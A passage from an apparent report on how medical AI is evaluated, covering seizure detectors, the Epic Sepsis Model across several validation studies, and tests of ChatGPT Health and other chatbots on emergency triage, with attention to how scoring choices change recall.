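The detector's recall barely changed, so it recognised seizures in the Danish patients about as well as in the others. If it had repeated its Siena performance in the contest, with 55% recall and 7 false alarms a day, it would have found 1.2 of the 2.2 seizures a day, giving a precision of 15% and an F1 score of 23%. The rarity of seizures alone therefore halves the score. Using its actual recall and 20 false alarms a day instead gives an F1 score of 11%, close to the 14% it received. The comparison is rough, because Mohammadi and Zarei pool all seizures and the contest averages by patient.

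SeizureTransformer, by contrast, raised far fewer alarms, both true and false, in the contest than on the Temple recordings, where its recall was 57% with 17 false alarms a day. This resembles the case of the mammography model that gave lower scores to images from Philips machines. If the Danish recordings also produced lower scores, a lower threshold might recover some of the missed seizures, but nobody can tell how many from results at a single threshold.

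Scoring by event rather than by second also affects the result, but it probably doesn't explain the fall. Mohammadi and Zarei scored the same outputs both ways for eight pairs of detector and dataset, and the event-based F1 score was higher in seven. SeizureTransformer's F1 score on the Temple recordings was 62% by event and 46% by second. Switching from seconds to events would therefore usually have raised a developer's score.

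Differences in scoring also make it hard to measure progress between contests. Dan and colleagues see "tangible progress" in their contest's winner compared with the leading Neureka entry, which had a recall of 12% at 1.44 false alarms a day. But Neureka used different recordings and time-aligned scoring, which gives only partial credit for a partly marked seizure, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

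For a hospital that has to rely on published results, those from continuous recordings are the best guide. Dan and colleagues ran the open-source entrants on other datasets and compared the resulting rankings with the contest's. The correlation was highest, at 0.82, for SeizeIT1, a Belgian set of long, continuous recordings. It was 0.73 for Siena, where researchers had selected some of the recordings, and 0.54 for Temple, which consists mostly of selected stretches around events.

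### The seizures and patients that detectors missed

Short seizures were the hardest to detect, as the medians of 48 and 118 seconds suggest. They offer less evidence, and many programs discard brief detections to avoid false alarms. The scoring also makes long seizures easier to detect by chance. With the tolerances, a 48-second seizure becomes a 138-second target, and a 118-second seizure becomes a 208-second target. If the 188 false alarms a day from one entrant, SD2025, came at random, at least one would start within about 26% of the shorter targets and 36% of the longer ones. Some of the noisiest detectors' recall is therefore probably due to chance, but this hardly affects a program with one or two false alarms a day.

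All 28 detectors missed one seizure, and the most widely detected seizure was detected by 26. False alarms overlapped much less. For 91% of them, fewer than a quarter of the detectors raised an alarm at the same point. A vote among several detectors might therefore remove many false alarms while keeping the seizures on which they agree.

The failures were concentrated in certain patients. In 15 of the 65, almost a quarter, all five leading detectors had an F1 score of zero, so none of them found a single seizure. Switching from one leading detector to another would have made no difference for these patients. If the winner scored zero in these 15, its F1 score must have averaged about 42% over the other 50 to give 32% overall.

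This is hidden stratification again, with each patient as a subgroup. Unlike the subgroups in the chest X-ray studies, these are easy to label because every recording belongs to a known patient. An evaluator can list recall for each patient without further expert work, then ask a neurologist what the patients with zero recall have in common.

### Newer detectors

The organisers have kept the contest open as a permanent benchmark, so developers can still submit new programs. Newer detectors have also appeared in other comparisons. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson (2026), in *LookAroundNet*, built one that classifies each 16-second stretch of EEG using the 32 seconds before and after it as well, as a human reader would. Its F1 score was higher than SeizureTransformer's on every test except event scoring on SeizeIT1, the dataset most like the contest's, where seizures fill just 0.08% of the time.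 There it found many more seizures and raised less than one extra false alarm a day, but its F1 score was still lower. Because it needs the 32 seconds of signal that follow each stretch, it suits later review better than a bedside alarm.

*EEGAgentBench* (Wu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 29 general-purpose language models could find seizures in recordings of up to four hours, using ten signal-analysis tools. GPT-5.4 had an event-based F1 score of 7%, its successor GPT-5.5 scored 53%, and GPT-5.6-sol scored higher still. These scores are not comparable with the contest winner's 32%, because the researchers used a public collection of recordings, removed the easiest ones and balanced the rest. Rarer seizures would lower the models' scores, just as they lowered eventNet's.

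### Silent failure when electrodes come loose

Even a detector with good recall on clean recordings can fail when an electrode dries out or loses contact. Mohammadi and Zarei added 36 kinds of disturbance to public recordings and ran four detectors on them, including SeizureTransformer. Strong noise like that from a poor contact reduced SeizureTransformer's recall on the Temple recordings from 57% to 6%. It also reduced false alarms to 4% of their usual rate, so staff would have noticed only that there were fewer alarms.

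The cause lies in a routine step before the network sees the signal. The program divides each channel by its standard deviation over the whole recording, so that loud and quiet recordings look alike. Slow electrode noise inflates this standard deviation. If s is the standard deviation of the real EEG and n that of the noise, the EEG reaches the network multiplied by

1 ÷ √(1 + n²/s²)

When the noise is twice as strong as the EEG, the seizure shrinks to 45% of its normal size. A later filter removes most of the noise but does not restore the signal. Mohammadi and Zarei recommend filtering first and using a measure of spread that is less sensitive to extreme values.

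They also checked whether a detector's uncertainty could be used to tell when its performance had dropped. They ran two of the detectors several times with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how often the runs agreed. Of the 53 disturbances that clearly reduced the F1 score, only 13 made the runs agree less. Under electrode noise the runs agreed more, because the networks assigned a higher probability to there being no seizure.

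Disturbances also delayed some of the remaining alarms. On clean Temple recordings, SeizureTransformer typically raised an alarm 9 seconds after the seizure began. Small changes to the signal, designed to suppress detections, increased the delay to 71 seconds. Event scoring gives full credit for such an alarm, although doctors treat a convulsive seizure as an emergency once it has lasted five minutes. Deliberate interference is unlikely in a hospital, and the electrode noise was simulated, so the study shows how these detectors can fail but not how often they would.

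## Hospital sepsis alerts: recall before and after clinicians act

A sepsis alert can come too late even before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis, because doctors often start treatment on suspicion. Whether evaluators count such an alert as a success depends on how they define sepsis, when they say it began, and whether they score whole patients or single predictions. Researchers have varied all three in testing the Epic Sepsis Model, and its measured recall has ranged from below 20% to above 80%.

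Epic Systems sells the electronic health record software that many US hospitals use. Every 15 or 20 minutes, its sepsis model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and the hospital chooses the threshold at which staff receive an alert. The first version, released in 2018, adds up weighted items from the record, including antibiotics that doctors have prescribed.

### The 2021 Michigan study

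The first version of Epic's sepsis model became widely known through *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), so its recall was 33%. Its precision was 12%. Its accuracy was about 80%, while a model that never raised an alert would have reached 93%.

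The AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, later pooled three studies of the first version and found an AUROC of 0.65, with values at individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Two of the three studies are not independent because they used Michigan patients from overlapping periods, but the AUROCs at the nine hospitals in the third were also below Epic's range.

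The Michigan researchers also counted the patients whom the model might have helped. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases, or one patient for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the study's researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have pushed recall below 33%, and changing the threshold cannot improve the AUROC. Epic had a stronger argument about the 183 patients, whom it said staff might otherwise have missed. If an alert is meant to catch patients whom staff overlook, its recall among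 those patients matters more than its recall among all patients, though staff would still have to work through the other 37 alerts.

Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about what the model should predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains the difference in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's medical centre. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used either public-health surveillance criteria or diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage. Singh considered billing codes too imprecise and pointed out that clinicians miss sepsis, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong. A model trained on Epic's labels learns to predict when clinicians will recognise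 sepsis, so it is of little help with patients whose sepsis they miss.

Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis from 2016, for the second version of the model. A company spokesperson, quoted in a news report held by the AI Incident Database, said that this definition did not exist when Epic developed the first version.

### Before sepsis and before treatment

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the first version could identify patients before clinicians suspected sepsis. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Nobody records when clinicians first suspect sepsis, so they treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs of suspicion. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before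 the patient met the sepsis criteria.

They then took each patient's highest score up to three different cut-off times, with the alert threshold still at 6:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's performance in the last row is no better than chance. Its precision of 5% equals the share of hospitalisations with sepsis, so patients with an alert were no more likely than others to develop it. The figures also imply that the model flagged about a fifth of all hospitalisations, and flagging a fifth at random would also have found about a fifth of the sepsis cases.

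Later accounts have confused these AUROCs with recall. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes the model as identifying high-risk patients in 87% of cases, falling to 63% and then to 53% before a blood culture. An AUROC of 0.53 is barely better than chance, but describing it as 53% of cases suggests that the model still found half the patients.

One explanation for the fall is that the model was using the clinicians' suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order enters the record, and the model raises its score, so the alert gives the doctor no new information. Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain traces of the answer. Excluding scores from after the blood culture order lowered AUROC to 0.53, the lowest among the four kinds of order. Doctors often order this test when they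 strongly suspect sepsis.

But earlier predictions are also harder because the record contains less. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The comparison model's drop was more than half as large even though it didn't use those orders, which suggests that leakage explains only part of the drop in Epic's model.

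The method may also have understated both models' performance. For a patient who develops sepsis, it uses only the scores from before treatment, often a few hours' worth, while for a patient without sepsis it may use the highest score from a stay of several days. The highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, which could help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect of timing on recall for the model's first version, in 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments. Over the whole stay, the model flagged 2,253 of 5,433 patients with sepsis, a recall of 41%. Half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun, so only about 21% of patients with sepsis had an alert beforehand. Sepsis followed within six hours of the alert in just 550 patients. The article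 reports a recall of 14.7% for this window, but that figure excludes patients with sepsis whose alerts fell outside it. Counting them as misses lowers recall to 10%.

### One patient scored five ways

An invented patient arrives at hospital and receives a score every hour, with an alert threshold of 25:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
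| Score | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 42 |

A doctor orders antibiotics at nine and a half hours. The score then jumps to 42, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at ten and a half hours.

Evaluating by patient uses only the highest score before the patient met the criteria. Evaluating by prediction treats each score as a separate forecast of whether sepsis will begin within a fixed period, called the horizon. With an eight-hour horizon, every score from hour 3 onward should have been high.

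| Method | Scores that should be high | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| By patient, before the criteria | Highest of ten (42) | 100% |
| By prediction, 8-hour horizon | Hours 3 to 10, of which one is | 12.5% |
| By prediction, 4-hour horizon | Hours 7 to 10, of which one is | 25% |
| By patient, before treatment | Highest of nine (8) | 0% |
| By prediction, before treatment, 8-hour horizon | Hours 3 to 9, of which none is | 0% |

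The result also depends on how sepsis is defined. If the evaluator dated its onset from the antibiotic order, as Epic did when developing the first version, the score of 42 would come after onset, and the first row would also be a miss.

A hospital could use the 100% figure if it only wanted to know how many patients with sepsis had an alert before meeting the criteria. The figure would badly mislead a hospital that hoped to start antibiotics sooner, because the alert came half an hour after clinicians had ordered them.

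### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released the second version in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with a large collection of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

In the largest test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. An encounter is a single emergency department visit or a longer stay. All four systems had retrained the model locally, and Wong and colleagues set a separate threshold in each so that recall by encounter was 60%. The results therefore show how many false alarms occurred at a recall they had chosen.

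| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters flagged per 1,000 (calculated) | 190 | 150 | 80 | 50 |
| Recall by prediction, 4-hour horizon | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
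| Precision by prediction, 4-hour horizon | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one. The old version's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and its precision at 60% recall was 7% to 14%, about half the new version's. Wong and colleagues ran the old version on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis, so this comparison is much more reliable than one between separate studies.

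A hospital cannot simply copy another's alert threshold. Reaching 60% recall required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have missed more patients with sepsis than using 14.

The 60% recall also leaves out some sepsis patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because these scores are unreliable. They therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time, which removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting those patients as misses lowers recall to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. A hospital needs these lower figures to know how many of its sepsis patients the alert will catch. They may be an unfair way to judge the model, though, because no model can give much warning of sepsis that is present on arrival.

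Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects sepsis that begins outside hospital more easily than sepsis that develops during a stay. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of cases at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, but only 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Wong and colleagues did not measure recall separately for the two kinds, so recall for patients who develop sepsis on a ward is unknown and could be well below 60%.

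### Patients and predictions

The model looks much worse when each prediction is evaluated separately. With a four-hour horizon, staff would have to handle 24 to 69 high scores for each one that correctly warned of sepsis. The range was 21 to 35 with a 12-hour horizon and 4 to 8 over the whole stay.

Some of these alerts are repeats for the same patient, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and a patient with one high score often has several. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, which greatly reduced the number of alerts but left precision low.

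Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the same data per patient and per prediction. They used 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, 1,049 of them with sepsis. The second version of the model ran silently there, without local training, and they applied a threshold of 25.

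When scored by patient, the model had an AUROC of 0.86, a recall of 62% and a precision of 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each true one. When each prediction was scored separately with an eight-hour horizon, the AUROC was 0.62 and precision was about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring by patient overstates the model's performance because it treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For a patient with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, a window the evaluator can identify only afterwards. For anyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. An alert at hour 1 for the invented patient would have been more than eight hours early, so scoring by prediction would count it as false, while scoring by patient would ignore it. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays, with a median of 4.7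 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the model had fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

Their method probably makes the contrast look larger than it would elsewhere. They calculated AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so giving higher scores in the early hours, when most sepsis begins, did not raise the model's AUROC. They also started counting two hours after admission. Wong and colleagues' AUROCs by prediction, between 0.75 and 0.86 at four hours, came from locally trained models, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to the way AUROC was calculated.

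When Tuttle and colleagues silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis suppressed useful later alerts. A hospital that silences alerts to spare its staff may therefore lose some of the recall it measured without silencing.

At Tufts, recall was lowest in the age group with the highest AUROC. Among patients under 34, AUROC was 0.87 but recall was 35%, so the model missed 35 of the 54 with sepsis. Among those over 69, AUROC was 0.75 and recall was 67%. The single threshold of 25 was too high for most of the younger patients with sepsis, much as the single mammography threshold was too high for images from Philips machines. Wong and colleagues audited their four health systems for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major ones except those linked to sepsis prevalence. But they compared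 AUROC rather than recall, so they could have missed a gap like the one at Tufts.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of the model against three definitions of sepsis in the same patients. They trained it locally to predict one of these, Sepsis-3, and then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in the north-eastern US. The other two definitions were SEP-1, which the US government uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which public-health officials use for surveillance.

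| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset dated from | Culture or antibiotics | Signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The broadest definition of sepsis yields more than twice as many cases as the strictest. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its precision was lower than under Sepsis-3 because fewer patients met the SEP-1 definition. An alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about six under SEP-1 and about four under Sepsis-3.

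The precision figures come from thresholds that balance recall against specificity, an approach Van Calster and colleagues reject. For Sepsis-3, the threshold was 9, which gave a recall of 82% and flagged 21% of all encounters. That recall is much higher than Wong and colleagues' 60%, mostly because the threshold is more lenient.

The choice of patients also affected the AUROC. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended in discharge, and sepsis was very rare among them. For patients admitted from the emergency department, AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. At a threshold of 18, which balanced recall and specificity in this group, the model found 69% of sepsis cases but flagged 36% of the patients. The overall AUROC of 0.89 was therefore high largely because it included patients who were well enough to go home. The same may be true of the high AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth,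 where half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less.

Another weakness of Sepsis-3 as a reference standard is that it counts patients only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, someone whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated therefore counts as not having it. These patients most need an alert, and they would lower the true recall without appearing in the results, as would the arrhythmias that both DeepRhythmAI and the technicians missed.

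The other weakness is that its onset may come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Eight cases are too few to establish a general figure, but if 7.0 hours is roughly right, the typical warning of 3.4 hours at Mass General Brigham would come after many clinicians already wanted to treat.

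### Version 2 before clinicians act

The second version seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions than the first. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model flagged a patient with sepsis, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order. The main article gives no recall for this comparison, so it does not show how many patients with sepsis the model would find before clinicians act.

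Dutta and colleagues had a more mixed result. AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. They nevertheless conclude that performance did not significantly degrade. The drop matters because a lactate test was the most common first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis in Kamran and colleagues' study. However, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the lactate analysis. That measure usually rises when events are more common, so the restriction may have left a sicker group of patients, among whom sepsis is harder to detect. If so, the lower AUROC does not prove that the model was relying on the lactate order.

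An alert can also prompt actions that later count as evidence that it was right. In Wong and colleagues' study, staff could see the second version's alerts, and a doctor who responded by ordering a culture and antibiotics would have helped the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, so a large effect is unlikely. In the silent tests at Tufts and Mass General Brigham, where alerts could not influence anyone, patient-level AUROCs were also within the range that Wong and colleagues found.

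### Effects on patients

A model's usefulness depends on whether staff act on its alerts as well as on its recall, so one with modest recall could still help if its alerts led to faster treatment. The best evidence comes from a randomised study of the Epic model's first version, described in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Between August and December 2019, one emergency department showed the alerts to the clinicians of 285 patients and silenced them for another 313. Patients whose clinicians saw the alerts received antibiotics sooner.

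This does not contradict Kamran and colleagues. An alert that only confirms a doctor's suspicion may still speed up treatment, and the study tested a workflow as well as a model. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director called the warning only the first step and credited the hospital's team-based workflow. The interview also cites a 20.6% reduction in sepsis deaths reported by customers, but customers with good results are more likely to report them.

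The evidence on deaths is weaker. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after an alert based on the first version came into use. That study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alert made staff more aware of sepsis, they may have diagnosed more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

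*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) avoids that problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. It covers 14,254 encounters after Epic's model became visible to clinicians, and uses statistical models trained on 86,884 earlier encounters to predict what would have happened without it. Mortality was 1.21%, against a predicted 1.82%, and antibiotic use was 43.5%, against a predicted 47.0%.

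The alert alone probably doesn't explain the drop in deaths. The drop amounts to a third of all expected inpatient deaths, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis. The period with alerts lasted only four months, from August to December, while the earlier period covered more than a year, so differences in season, patients or other care could have contributed.

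## Chatbot triage: how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies

Unlike a sepsis alert, which goes to a doctor or nurse who can check the patient, a chatbot's advice goes straight to the patient, so nobody may notice when it is wrong. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York were testing it on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care.

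The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed, so its recall for emergencies was 48%. Yet its advice was acceptable for 80% of the study's test cases in their basic form. Here too, accuracy alone would not have revealed the low recall, though the recall figure comes from very few cases.

### Sixty vignettes and four levels of urgency

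Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote two vignettes for each of 30 scenarios, from a sore throat to suspected appendicitis. Each vignette was a short first-person account by an invented patient. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. As with the altered intensive-care records, the reference standard had to come from medical judgement.

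Three physicians on the research team independently assigned each vignette to a level of urgency, using published guidelines:

- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: book a doctor's appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: get medical attention in one to two days
- D: leave for an emergency department immediately

The physicians agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They assigned a single triage level to half the vignettes and considered two neighbouring levels equally acceptable for the other half.

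Each vignette had 16 variants, which combined two races and two genders, with or without a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, and with or without an obstacle to getting care. That made 960 prompts, each sent in a new conversation. Each prompt asked for an explanation of up to 150 words, a single letter and a confidence score. It instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

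| Reference label | Vignettes | Responses | Acceptable | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |
| A or B | 2 | 32 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B or C | 4 | 64 | 75.0% | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| C or D | 24 | 384 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

Overall, 81% of the 960 responses were acceptable. The rate was 80% for the 60 reference variants, in which the patient is a white man who faces no obstacle to care and whom nobody has reassured.

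### Acceptable ranges of labels

Accepting two levels is reasonable when doctors would differ. A patient with a suspected blood clot in the leg, for example, might go to an emergency department now or see a doctor tomorrow. But a vignette labelled "C or D" can rarely reveal a missed emergency, because the chatbot's answer is counted as wrong only if it chooses A or B.

The 24 vignettes with this label account for almost half of all acceptable responses. They include suspected appendicitis and bleeding from the stomach or upper gut. A program that always answered C would be right on 38 of the 60 vignettes, or 63%, but would miss every emergency. ChatGPT Health's accuracy was 66% on vignettes with a single correct level.

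The ranges also shrink the denominator for recall. Only four vignettes had D as their sole correct answer, so the 52% miss rate is based on 33 misses in 64 responses.

### Asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis

The four vignettes describe two patients, each with and without objective data. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and got only partial relief from using an inhaler four times. The other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

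| Emergencies missed | With objective data | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

ChatGPT Health missed 88% of the asthma emergencies and 16% of the ketoacidosis emergencies, so the 52% average is far from the rate for either condition. In every missed case, it chose triage level C, which is less urgent than an emergency.

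After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. Across all six diagnoses, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. The team ran the extra tests on January 27, more than two weeks after the main ones, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

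Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to cases with an "element of time", in which the chatbot had to judge how long the patient could wait (OPB, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). The researchers chose the mix of diagnoses, so neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of the share of real emergencies ChatGPT Health would miss.

### The design effect

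Sixteen versions of one vignette are not 16 independent patients. If the chatbot misjudges the asthma patient once, it will probably do so again when only the patient's gender changes. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants per vignette, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results for two variants of the same vignette. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, meaning one result doesn't help predict another, and 16 when ρ is 1, meaning all 16 variants give the same result. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would carry the same information.

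If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, and the 64 emergency responses carry as much information as 64 ÷ 8.5, or about eight, independent cases. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so it is almost three times as wide as it would be if the 64 responses were independent.

The assumed ρ is not extreme. Results from the four vignettes imply a ρ of about 0.6, which would give an effective sample size of about six cases, although four vignettes are too few to estimate ρ well. Even six may be too high, because the vignettes describe only two patients. The formula also accounts only for random error, so it can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of diagnoses.

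One peer reviewer made much the same point, writing that "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations barely affect its output. Responses to the same vignette were not independent, and Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for this in their main statistical models.

The variants were useful for testing whether irrelevant details change the advice. Comparing two versions of the same patient removes the differences between patients, so a high correlation between versions makes the comparison more precise. Where two triage levels were acceptable, reassurance from a friend or relative raised the share of recommendations that differed from the baseline, from 3.3% to 13.3%. According to the study's abstract, most shifts were towards less urgent care, but this was a narrow majority of 21 out of 40. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect,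 though the data could not rule out important differences.

The design effect also weakens one of the study's most alarming claims. ChatGPT Health can display a banner linking to a US suicide and crisis line. The team tested it on 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts and concluded that the banner appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk. It appeared in 23 of 96 responses for patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method in mind, and in 16 of 96 for patients who had identified a method. But most vignettes triggered the banner in all 16 variants or in none, so the comparison is effectively between two of six vignettes and one of six. Ten of the 14 vignettes never triggered the banner, which is the stronger finding.

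### First replication study: new scenarios

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the 52% was due to the exam-like prompt. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, Australia, so they tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead. Their results therefore cannot directly confirm or refute the original figure.

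Their first study used 17 new scenarios written by language models under a physician's direction. Five models answered the scenarios in the original exam format and also when they were phrased as ordinary patient messages, with no restrictions on the answer. Two language-model judges converted the free-text answers into letters. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with ordinary messages. The models recognised diabetic ketoacidosis every time, but the patient in the new scenario was much sicker than in the original.

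The researchers then took their asthma scenario and changed only the form of the answer, running each version 25 times:

| Emergency correctly identified | Single letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models consistently advised emergency care when they answered in their own words, but usually chose a lower level of care when they had to answer with a letter. An evaluator who saw only the letters would conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro could not recognise this emergency. The effect is far too large to be chance, but all the runs used the same patient, so it may not apply to other patients.

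The wording of the vignette also mattered. On the original symptoms-only asthma vignette, in the original letter format, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 variants. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only seven, despite a perfect score on the new asthma scenario. On the original symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the emergency in all eight variants without a reassuring friend or relative, but in only one of the eight that included one.

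### Second replication study: the original vignettes

The first study had changed several things at once. For the second, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the reference variants of the 60 original vignettes and compared four formats. They had a language model rewrite each vignette as an everyday message without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Six models then answered each vignette twice in every format except the second one below, which they answered once.

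| Patient's message | Form of answer | Accuracy | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Explanation, letter and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Everyday rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
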